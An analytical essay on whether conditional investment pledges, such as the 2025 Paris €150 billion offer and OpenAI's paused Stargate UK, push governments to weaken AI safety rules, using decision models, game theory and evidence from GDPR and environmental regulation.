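# Does investment conditionality weaken AI safety regulation?

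## What investment conditionality is and which AI safety rules are at stake

In February 2025, at a summit on artificial intelligence (AI) in Paris, more than 20 investment firms made a conditional offer to spend €150 billion on AI in Europe over five years. According to the launch announcement, reprinted in Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*, the firms would spend the money "when Europe succeeds in creating a transparent and targeted, competition-driven AI framework".

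Investment conditionality means that an investor or a government makes an investment depend on the host government's policy. The relevant condition here is lighter AI safety rules. These rules impose binding duties, such as testing, risk assessment, incident reporting or security, to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Investors also bargain over tax, copyright and planning, but those are separate subjects.

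Economists mostly use "conditionality" for the conditions a government attaches to its support for firms. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) studies governments that give a firm a grant, a loan or a tax break and ask in return for something the firm would normally count as a cost, such as training workers or greening its production. The paper also mentions an older and more contentious use, in which an international lender gives a poorer country money and its government has to cut spending or change regulations. Investment conditionality resembles this older kind, but with a private fund or a foreign state as the financier. The state used to attach conditions to its own money, and now financiers may attach conditions to their cooperation with the state. The researcher Leevi Saari calls this change an "inversion of conditionality", a term that Warso (2026),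 in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, applies to the Paris offer.

### What counts as a condition

The Paris launch included both lobbying and investment conditionality, which are easy to confuse. In *Launching the 'EU AI Champions Initiative'* (2025), General Catalyst, the American venture capital firm that organised the group, lobbied Europe to simplify its regulations and harmonise its technology laws. It offered arguments without withholding anything, and did not mention the €150 billion. The press announcement set a condition by tying the money to the rules.

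Investment conditionality differs from campaign funding and ordinary tax incentives. A company that funds candidates who favour light regulation may get light regulation by influencing who holds office, but it has not offered the country anything. With an ordinary tax incentive, the government makes the offer, sets the terms, and pays any firm that qualifies. An investor who says "we will build here if you drop the testing requirement" is asking for something the government never offered. One company can use all three approaches in the same month, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them worked.

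The money may be private or state-backed. Venture capital firms, private equity firms and AI companies invest to earn a return. State-backed money comes from sovereign wealth funds, public banks or promises between governments in trade deals. A foreign government may want things that a fund does not care about, and it can bring tariffs into the same negotiation. National governments can also put conditions on the public money they give their own states or provinces. The two types mix in practice. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, counted €150 billion of private money towards the €200 billion headline figure in *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

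Conditions can also be promises or threats. An investment pledge is a public promise of future spending, usually not legally binding. In an exit threat, a firm says it will leave a place that adopts a rule, or withhold products or projects from it. In principle both offer the government the same bargain, but they leave different evidence. If the government adopts the rule anyway, everyone can see whether the firm leaves. A lapsed pledge is much harder to interpret. The Paris investors, for example, also required "viable investment opportunities", so they could decline to invest whatever Europe did to its laws.

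Finally, a condition may be stated or tacit. A tacit condition is not written down. For example, a company announces a data centre, its executives complain about a draft law in another meeting, and the minister makes the connection alone. Tacit conditions may be more common, though nobody can count them. Even stated conditions can be vague. Warso calls the Paris pledge "explicitly conditional" and reads it as a demand for deregulation, which seems right, but the investors never specified which law had to change or by how much. Communications of the ACM's *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap* reports that when a journalist asked the group for more, a spokeswoman repeated that the capital was ready and gave no further details. It would be difficult for anyone, including the investors, to show whether Europe had met such a condition.

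Additionality is the part of a promised investment that would not have come without the condition being met. The €150 billion included "previously raised funds" as well as new capital, and Warso asks whether much of it would have come to Europe anyway. Where additionality is low, a government that loosens a rule gains little investment it would not otherwise have received.

### Regulatory chill and investor-state arbitration

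A government may also decide not to adopt or enforce a rule it would otherwise have chosen, even when nobody has made it an offer, because it fears how investors will react. This is called regulatory chill, and the classic fear is a claim for compensation. Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, includes cases where a government regulates but weakens the measure until it has lost most of its effect. Tienhaara limits the hypothesis to some instances, because if governments always backed down, there would be no compensation claims to study.

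Investors usually bring such claims through investor-state arbitration, also called investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS). In an investment treaty, two or more states promise to protect each other's investors. An investor who thinks a state has broken that promise can bypass the local courts and claim compensation before three arbitrators. The investor picks one, the state picks one, and the two sides agree on the third or let an arbitration body appoint one. Tienhaara puts the number of bilateral treaties with this system at over 3,000. The United Nations had counted 767 known disputes by the start of 2017, probably an undercount because the system is not very transparent. Arbitrators can order the state to pay, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars and in a few cases billions, but they cannot strike down a law. Any effect of ISDS on regulation therefore comes from governments' fear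 of having to pay.

### Five ways to weaken a rule

Weakening covers five things a government can do to a rule. The examples below illustrate these actions but are not evidence that an investor caused any of the decisions.

- It never proposes the rule. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined in autumn 2026 to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.
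- It withdraws the rule. In early 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI to claim compensation.
- It dilutes the rule. The EU's AI Act of 2024 obliged companies to ensure that their staff understood the AI they worked with. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and companies now only have to take measures that support such understanding.
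- It delays the rule. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for these uses, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products.
- It leaves the rule unenforced. For the year up to August 2026, developers of the most advanced models had duties under the AI Act that the Commission had no power to enforce. Legislators had planned that gap from the beginning, so it weakened nothing, but a regulator that chose not to use its powers would produce the same situation.

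The last form is the hardest to detect from outside. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. That may be sensible supervision, but a regulator that was afraid to use its formal powers would also hold many dialogues.

Whether a rule has weakened depends on the starting point. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict successor. California's rules are therefore weaker than SB 1047 would have made them, but stronger than they were in 2024, when the state had no AI safety statute.

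Weakening a rule can improve matters if the rule costs a great deal and prevents very little harm. The EU made this kind of case for the Omnibus. Companies needed technical standards to comply and national bodies to assess them, and both were late, which made the burden heavier than legislators had expected. Legislators also wrote that the changes would not reduce the level of protection. That claim is debatable, because people affected by high-risk systems now wait an extra 16 months for the duties to apply. But the late standards and assessment bodies are a respectable reason for the delay, and would be even if investors had been asking for it. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems for producing sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material.

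### The rules at stake in December 2026

Most of the rules at stake deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a few governments have written binding safety duties for these models.

The European Union has by far the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2025, a company has had to notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and mitigate the model's "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. Most of the companies concerned have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is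 higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, did not move any of these dates. It even widened the AI Office's exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, to AI systems from companies in the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. So the best-known loosening of AI law in Europe mostly affected high-risk uses and did not change the timetable for frontier models. Any claim that investors got the AI Act weakened therefore has to specify which part.

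California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. It requires developers to disclose how they manage the risk but does not require the state to approve a model before release.

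New York was still considering its own bill when California acted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the Californian law. The negotiated version requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026 the law does not yet bind anyone, so it is an obvious candidate for delay or further amendment.

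South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry or requires companies to label AI-generated content. Its safety duties, which cover risk assessment and risk management, apply to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The government announced that it would not fine companies for at least the first year.

The United Kingdom has no such statute. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with their developers' agreement, and developers can legally refuse. Narayan argued against a bill on the grounds that Britain lacks the energy and data centres for "superintelligence", AI that would surpass human abilities, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated English law, because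 developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners but are not prohibited from training. The UK is an awkward case for the question of conditionality because investors could weaken only a future rule.

### The counterfactual problem

A rule that changed after an investment pledge may have changed for other reasons. The claim that an investment condition weakened a rule depends on what would have happened to the rule without the condition, which nobody can observe.

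In February 2025, the EU launched its InvestAI initiative and scrapped the AI Liability Directive at practically the same moment, and PEX Network's *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive* reports both in one headline. Despite the timing, the public investment offer can hardly have caused the withdrawal, which officials must have prepared earlier. Private conversations before the summit could have played a role, but the headline doesn't show whether they did. The Commission had also already begun a broad push to cut companies' reporting obligations, and Tech Policy Press' *Can the EU's Dual Strategy of Regulation and Investment Redefine AI Leadership?* treats the withdrawal as another sign of that push.

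The Omnibus came some 17 months after the pledge, and that timing is consistent with at least three explanations. The investors' condition may have influenced the legislators. Worry about Europe's competitiveness may have produced both the pledge and the amendments. Or the investors may have expected simplification and asked for it anyway, which is an easy way to look influential.

A rule that stays the same is no easier to interpret, since the government might have tightened it without investor pressure. For this reason, Tienhaara, drawing on the legal scholar Jonathan Bonnitcha, calls the most hidden kind of regulatory chill extremely difficult to measure. When officials drop an idea before they draft anything, a researcher has to establish both what rule would otherwise have existed and which of many considerations led them to drop it. Interviews, case studies and statistical comparisons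 can each help establish this, with varying success. In the UK case, Breese reports copyright and a shortage of infrastructure as the minister's reasons, and doesn't mention investors. If investors had also influenced the decision, an outsider would still see only that there is no bill.

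## How a conditional investment can change a government's decision

An investment condition can affect a rule only through the officials who write the rule. They have to hear of the condition, or imagine one, and believe it. They then weigh the investment they might lose against the rule they might give up, and decide whether to go ahead. Officials can misjudge at any step, so an investor can influence their decision with a false threat.

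Suppose an AI company says it will build a data centre in a country unless parliament requires independent testing of frontier models. The threat is easy to make, and a company has reason to make it whether it would really build elsewhere or has already picked the site and wants to avoid paying for the tests. Officials therefore learn little from the threat itself and have to look at other evidence, such as whether the company has bought land, whether rival sites have enough electricity, and whether it carried out its last threat.

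The officials need to estimate how much the rule would lower the chance of getting the investment. Call their estimate q. If they think the company is 80 percent likely to build without the rule and 40 percent likely with it, q is 0.4. If they think it is 40 percent likely to build either way, q is zero.

V is the investment's net local value. Taxes and wages add to it, while subsidies and the strain on the grid and water supply reduce it. V is usually far below the announced figure, because much of a data centre's budget pays for chips made elsewhere. Some residents would say V is negative. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), local opposition in the United States has blocked or delayed dozens of AI infrastructure projects worth billions.

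B is how much more the stricter rule is worth to the officials than the weaker version. It includes the extra harm they expect the stricter rule to prevent and any votes or reputation they gain from it, minus the cost of compliance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models AI providers whose business customers will pay more for a safer model because they bear some of the costs when a model is unsafe. Such providers invest in safety even without a rule, so the stricter rule adds less safety, and B is smaller than it would be if they did nothing.

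A government weakens the rule when q × V exceeds B. Ministries don't actually do this calculation, and officials may give more weight to V because a minister can more easily take credit for a new data centre than for preventing an accident. Still, the formula helps identify what people disagree about when they argue over a concession.

### How an empty threat can succeed

A hypothetical government expects an AI campus to bring a net local value of €200 million. It believes a testing rule would reduce the chance of a €50 billion AI disaster by 0.1 percentage points, an expected benefit of €50 million. The investor says it will go elsewhere if the rule passes, but it chose the site mainly for its electricity supply, and the rule hardly matters to it.

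| | What officials believe | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the campus without the rule | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of the campus with the rule | 40% | 70% |
| q | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| q × V | €80 million | €20 million |
| B | €50 million | €50 million |
| Better choice | Drop the rule | Keep the rule |

The officials drop the rule, giving up €50 million of protection for €20 million of expected investment, though they believe they have made a net gain of €30 million. The threat works whenever they believe q is above 0.25, whatever its true value.

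The government is unlikely to find out whether its concession brought the campus. The campus will probably come, and the minister who opens it will credit the concession. But with these numbers, seven out of every eight campuses that come after such a concession would have come anyway.

Mistakes about V can be worse. If officials use a headline figure of €2 billion instead of the net value, a q of just 0.03 is enough to make them drop the rule. B is the least certain of the three. An official who thinks the rule cuts the risk by one in ten thousand values it at €5 million and would drop it even knowing the true q. So two officials who agree about the investor can disagree about the concession because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

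Officials can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a genuine threat. If the true q is 0.4, keeping the rule costs them €80 million in expected investment for protection worth €50 million. Which mistake is more common depends on how much strict rules drive AI investment away.

A government can sometimes reduce q without changing the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises governments to offer data-centre developers faster reviews instead of subsidies, in return for commitments such as clean energy or grid investment. Where a government can shorten approval times, Carnegie expects it to have a lot of influence over the terms. A developer who gets its permits a year earlier may well accept a testing rule.

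### Deference without a demand

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that investors often don't need to say anything to influence a government. In a market economy, firms make most decisions about investment and jobs. A government can't order them to invest, and high unemployment can bring it down. Officials therefore take care of business interests without having to be "bribed, duped, or pressured", a phrase Blokland quotes in *Politics is no Match for Business*. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

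Lindblom's 1982 article *The Market as Prison* describes the punishment as automatic. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of the minimum wage. No party proposes doubling the minimum wage overnight, because firms would cut jobs and move capital abroad. The firms don't have to coordinate or make threats. In the decision rule, this means officials imagine the condition and estimate q themselves.

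This kind of deference leaves no record, because officials drop the idea before anyone writes a letter, holds a meeting or drafts a bill. Occasionally the reason becomes public. Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that when the UK put off a comprehensive AI bill, policymakers worried that overly prescriptive rules might scare off investment.

Lindblom thought business also shapes what voters want, through advertising, lobbying and teaching materials. If so, firms can lower B as well as raise officials' estimate of q, because politicians gain less from a strict rule when few voters want it.

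The theory's problem is that it fits almost any outcome. A weak rule can be read as deference to business, and a strict one as a case where business didn't get its way, which Lindblom accepted could happen. In 1977 he even thought governments had been slowly gaining ground on business. Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state that competed with others for the plant. Ministers courted Elon Musk, and the state took on rezoning, access roads and the relocation of a railway station. But at the start of 2022, months after production should have begun, Tesla still had only provisional permits because environmental checks and appeals were continuing. It complained loudly about the rules but still opened the factory in March. Brandenburg's extensive help to Tesla was not the same as relaxing the rules.

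### Bargaining power after the money is spent

An investor can only threaten to stay away while it still has other options. Raymond Vernon built the "obsolescing bargain" model on this point in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. Before investing, a multinational company can choose between countries, so the host government has to offer good terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't take the mine with it, so the government can raise taxes, add conditions or seize the mine. After Chile nationalised its American-owned copper mines in 1971, Anaconda got no compensation, whereas Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, was compensated almost in full.

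Investors anticipate that a government can reopen a deal after they have spent their money. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) treats this as a "hold-up problem". A company that expects it may not invest unless the government can bind itself. This is why companies want stability agreements, which are contracts that make later changes very difficult, and value investment treaties that bind future governments.

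An AI company gains little if parliament drops a testing requirement this year and the next parliament brings it back, so it will ask for a promise that lasts. Such a promise is worse for the public than a one-off concession, because a later government may learn that frontier models are more dangerous than previously thought and then have to choose between keeping the weaker rule and facing a compensation claim. The minister who made the promise will probably have left office by then.

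The evidence that bargains obsolesce, meaning that power shifts to the host government after a company invests, is strong for mining and oil and much weaker elsewhere. Kobrin's 1987 study of 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries, *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, found that bargaining power mattered but did not inherently shift towards the host as it does in extractive industries. Eden and colleagues explain that manufacturers can keep offering new technology and investment, so the host still needs them. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest when companies first wanted access to the market, and the companies gained power once they had local suppliers and partners.

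AI data centres probably resemble car plants more than copper mines. The building and its grid connection can't move, but the chips need replacing within years, so the operator always has another round of spending to withhold. The country may also come to depend on the services. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists society's dependence on AI and AI companies' influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain the technology, and rates the influence as reversible but the dependence as difficult to reverse. A government that gives way now and plans to tighten the rule after the campus opens is relying on Vernon's model in the kind of industry where it has performed worst.

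### Two governments and one investor

Competition between countries makes it harder for a government to refuse an investor's condition. Suppose two countries, North and South, want the same €200 million campus, and each values its own testing rule at €50 million. If both keep their rules or both drop them, each has a 50 percent chance of getting the campus. If only one drops its rule, that country gets the campus. The table gives each country's expected value in millions of euros, with North's first.

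| | South keeps the rule | South drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps the rule** | 150, 150 | 50, 200 |
| **North drops the rule** | 200, 50 | 100, 100 |

North does better by dropping its testing rule whatever South does. If South keeps its rule, North gets 200 by dropping its own and 150 by keeping it. If South drops its rule, North gets 100 by dropping its own and 50 by keeping it. South faces the same choice, so both drop the rule and get 100 each, although they would have had 150 each if both had kept it. Neither now has a testing rule, and the campus is no more likely to come to either of them than before.

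This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually mean by a race to the bottom. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same ordering of payoffs for two countries deciding whether to pause or advance their AI programmes. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal describe a similar problem with investment treaties, where a few poor countries that sign can tip all the others into signing, and every country ends up worse off.

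The countries race to drop their rules only if q × V exceeds B, which is also the condition for a single government to drop its rule. In the table, a country that drops its rule alone raises its chance of getting the campus by 50 percentage points, so q is 0.5. Suppose it raises its chance by only 10 points. If South keeps its rule, North gets 150 by keeping its own and 120 by dropping it. If South drops its rule, North gets 130 by keeping its own and 100 by dropping it. North does better by keeping its rule in both cases, and so does South, so both countries keep their rules.

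In a market too large to leave, q may be small. If a rule applies to every model sold in a country, a developer can't escape it by building its data centre across the border. The EU's AI Act has this kind of reach, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that some see this as an attempt to stop developers avoiding the Act by moving. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that companies can shift computing to a place with lower data-centre taxes, but that consumption is harder to relocate. A small country has less protection, since a developer might stop selling there altogether. Even in a large market, an investor can refuse to build as a bargaining tactic.

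Some investors may also value clear rules. A company planning a ten-year project might prefer a country with a settled testing law to one where parliament reconsiders the law every year. In that case q is negative, and a government that weakens its rule loses investment. This seems plausible for cheap disclosure duties, but less plausible for a rule that lets a regulator stop a release.

Some of the benefit of a country's rule on frontier models goes to other countries, but the table assumes that each country keeps all of it. North can require testing and still suffer an attack by someone using an untested model from South. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competing AI labs, calls the corresponding effect between companies a hazard externality. Suppose €30 million of each rule's €50 million benefit goes to the other country. Each government then counts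 only €20 million, so a q just above 0.1 is enough to start the race. If both drop their rules, each country still loses €50 million.

A government that thinks it is behind in AI may be especially willing to accept an investor's conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment tested individuals in a simplified game, so it is only suggestive evidence of how governments behave.

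### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that countries are already in such a race over AI. The race rests on a belief Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. AI companies encourage this belief. OpenAI, for example, told the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would push development to places with minimal oversight. Abiri argues that the belief depends on three premises, all of them false. These premises correspond fairly well to V, q and B.

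The V premise is that a country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead. Abiri replies that leads disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, as costs fell, many developers released their models openly, and researchers carried knowledge between companies. In December 2026 the best openly available Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American ones, so short leads persist. Abiri accepts that a short lead could matter if it brought a decisive security advantage. For most countries that want a data centre, however, the premise doesn't matter, because they want jobs, tax revenue and computing capacity, and can get them without leading the world.

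The q premise, that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, is the one closest to investment conditionality. Abiri's evidence against it is weak. The article cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI. IBM cut the time it needed to clear third-party data by 58 percent after adopting data standards, which shows that good internal procedures help but is little evidence about the effects of binding law. British financial firms that completed testing under a regulator's supervision attracted 6.6 times more investment than their peers, but they may have been better firms to begin with.

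One of Abiri's examples supports the other side. To show that China regulates too, Abiri notes that a mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, which is a long delay if leads in AI last only months. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do real damage, and concludes that how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle q for any particular rule.

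Some of the warnings that Abiri quotes also have little to do with safety. Anthropic said American developers might have to relocate overseas if the United States failed to meet their energy needs. In a UK consultation on copyright, OpenAI said investment would go to places whose regulations encourage AI development. An official who applies such warnings to a testing rule will overestimate q.

One premise of the case for deregulation is that getting ahead makes a country safer than careful regulation would. Abiri argues that deregulation instead leaves everyone more exposed, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, later to biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that no government controls. This is the strongest part of Abiri's argument, because officials can easily overlook these dangers when they compare a campus with compliance costs.

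But a large shared danger doesn't make it rational for one government to hold back alone. Abiri writes that the only way to win is "not to play", but in the table, a country that refuses to play while its rival drops the rule gets 50, and the rival gets 200. Holding back alone makes sense only if q × V is smaller than the protection a country gets from its own rule, and in that case there was no dilemma. Otherwise governments need an agreement and a way to check that the others are keeping it. Abiri's account of existing agreements is discouraging. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, contained one binding commitment, to meet again.

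## Whether strict rules drive AI investment away

Two countries will compete to drop their safety rules only if those rules strongly influence where companies invest, meaning that q, as used above, is large. An official who receives a threat can't observe q, but can start by asking whether the company would escape the rule by carrying out the threat, which is easier to answer.

### Where AI is built and where it is sold

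AI companies invest in a country in two ways. They build or rent data centres there, and they develop models or sell them to local customers. Data centre developers build where they can get electricity, land, chips and planning permission soon enough and at an acceptable price. A data centre's users can be almost anywhere. Some customers, such as public services and banks, want a model to run inside the country, but most people who use a chatbot don't know or care where the servers are.

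Most AI safety rules, including the EU's AI Act, apply to whoever sells in the market. South Korea's AI Basic Act also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users. If a developer moved a planned campus from France to Texas in protest against the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks, it would still have to assess them to serve French customers.

A developer can escape such a rule by withdrawing its product, but then it loses the customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) ranks Britain among the company's top five markets for paid subscribers and for developers who build on its models. Leaving would make commercial sense only if a British testing law cost the company more than its profit from all those customers. A developer could carry out a threat to move a data centre cheaply, but the move would have little to do with the rule.

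A developer could avoid some safety rules by building elsewhere, because the rules would apply to the place where the work is done. Examples are a law that required a licence for each large training run, or one that set security standards for the buildings that hold a model. It is also harder to fine a company that has no staff or property in the country. Copyright isn't a safety rule, but it also depends on location, because courts generally apply the law of the country where the copying happened. In 2025 Getty Images dropped its claim in London that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

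### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK with the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a London data-centre company, in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The project was part of a £31 billion package that American technology companies announced alongside a technology deal between the British and American governments, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). OpenAI itself promised only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 advanced chips in early 2026, meaning it would consider renting them from Nscale, and the number might later grow to 31,000. By comparison, the EU wants at least 100,000 such chips in each of its planned "gigafactories".

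On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. "Regulation" here probably does not mean AI safety rules, since Britain has no AI safety statute. Knobloch's *High energy costs and regulations* reports that the company told Politico its decisions depended on predictable rules on issues such as copyright.

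The timing fits that explanation. The British government had wanted to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner objected, and musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against the plan. In March 2026 the government dropped it as its preferred option and ruled out immediate reform, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026). It didn't choose a replacement, and Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) describes all the options as still open. OpenAI also has a legal reason for caution, according to The Next Web (2026), because a data centre in Britain brings its operator under British jurisdiction and could expose the company to liability or costs that it doesn't face in the United States.

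That argument would be stronger for a data centre meant for training models, though, because the dispute was about training. OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a way to run its models on British soil for public services, finance, research and national security. It could have trained those models in Texas and still run them in Northumberland.

The energy explanation is also incomplete. British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project. In a parliamentary answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), Narayan, the AI minister, said that energy pricing had not changed since the government created the growth zone where Stargate UK was to be based. High prices were a good reason never to start, but they don't explain why OpenAI changed its mind. Verdict reports that the government plans to provide relief on energy costs in its growth zones from 2027,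 a year after OpenAI was due to start renting, so OpenAI did have a reason to wait.

OpenAI was cutting back ambitious spending plans ahead of a stock market listing, according to Bloomberg Law. Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites 'high energy costs'* notes that a month before the pause, OpenAI had reorganised its Stargate teams to rent more servers from cloud companies and build fewer data centres itself. That shift explains less of the pause than it seems to, because OpenAI had planned to rent in Britain from the start, but a company short of cash will also rent less.

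British observers were sceptical of OpenAI's explanation for the pause. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* found no planning applications and no construction for new capacity at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, told the magazine that copyright and energy were real concerns but probably not the whole story, and that the pause might be meant to press for clearer government support. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because European countries have similar copyright problems. OpenAI has a Stargate site in Norway, which has plenty of hydropower and adopts most of the EU's single-market law. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, thought Britain needed an AI bill to give investors clarity, which would make q negative.

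The public evidence doesn't show which of OpenAI's reasons mattered most, but none of them involves a safety rule. If Britain had been considering a testing law in April 2026, dropping it would not have met any condition OpenAI had named.

Since then the data centre has stalled, while OpenAI's other business in Britain has grown. In late April the government pointed to the company's plans for a large permanent office in London, according to Parallel Parliament's *Capital Investment* (2026). Verdict reported that talks with Nscale were continuing. The copyright question remains open. By October, Kirkwood was describing investment pledges linked to the deal as abandoned.

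Another project with Nscale lost its main customer that month when Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion data centre in Loughton, Essex. The partners had already moved the opening from 2026 to 2027 while they waited for newer Nvidia chips and full planning approval. Then the date for a grid connection slipped to the 2030s (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Nscale says it remains committed to the site. Chips, planning and power delayed the project, in a country that places no legal requirements on frontier developers.

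### What investors did after earlier strict rules

Single cases aren't enough to estimate q, but economists have measured how investors responded to other strict rules. The closest example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Like the AI Act, it applies to companies anywhere that serve people in the EU.

Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They subtracted the US change from the EU change to cancel out any worldwide boom or slump. Relative to US ventures, EU ventures closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller.

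These are large effects, but the study covers only the first months, when nobody knew how strictly regulators would enforce the law. The method also counts some money twice. If an investor moves €1 million from a Berlin start-up to a Boston one, the gap between the two regions widens by €2 million. The study could also understate the effect, because the American companies it uses for comparison had to comply too if they had European customers. In *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022), Garrett Johnson lists finding a suitable comparison group among the main difficulties in this literature, but concludes that most studies found harm to firms. For example, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that launches of new ones fell by half. The investment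 study is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain.

Companies can't escape a rule on sales by moving, yet investment in European companies still seems to have fallen relative to investment in American ones. The likely reason is that young companies sell at home first. A Berlin start-up has to comply from its first customer, while a Boston start-up can grow for years before it needs European users. A rule on sales can therefore make local start-ups less attractive to investors without causing any established company to leave.

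How far this applies to AI depends on the rule. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses resemble the GDPR, since they apply to many ordinary companies, including small ones that sell hiring or credit-scoring software. Duties for frontier models apply to a handful of developers with billions to spend. A start-up that raises €5 million won't train a frontier model, so its investors have little reason to care about incident-reporting rules for the companies that do. They might care if those companies passed on the cost or kept their best models out of Europe.

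Environmental rules offer a harder test because they usually apply where a factory stands, so a company can escape them by moving. Economists distinguish the pollution haven effect, in which stricter rules push some production abroad, from the pollution haven hypothesis, in which dirty industry as a whole migrates to countries with lax rules. The evidence supports the first, more modest claim. Rema Hanna's 2010 study of American multinationals found that companies affected by tighter clean-air rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. It also found that, contrary to the pollution haven hypothesis, heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries.

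Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the field in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They found small but statistically significant losses of trade, jobs and plants in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, closeness to customers, the quality of local workers and the supply of raw materials mattered far more. (Whether governments lower their environmental standards to attract investors is a separate question.)

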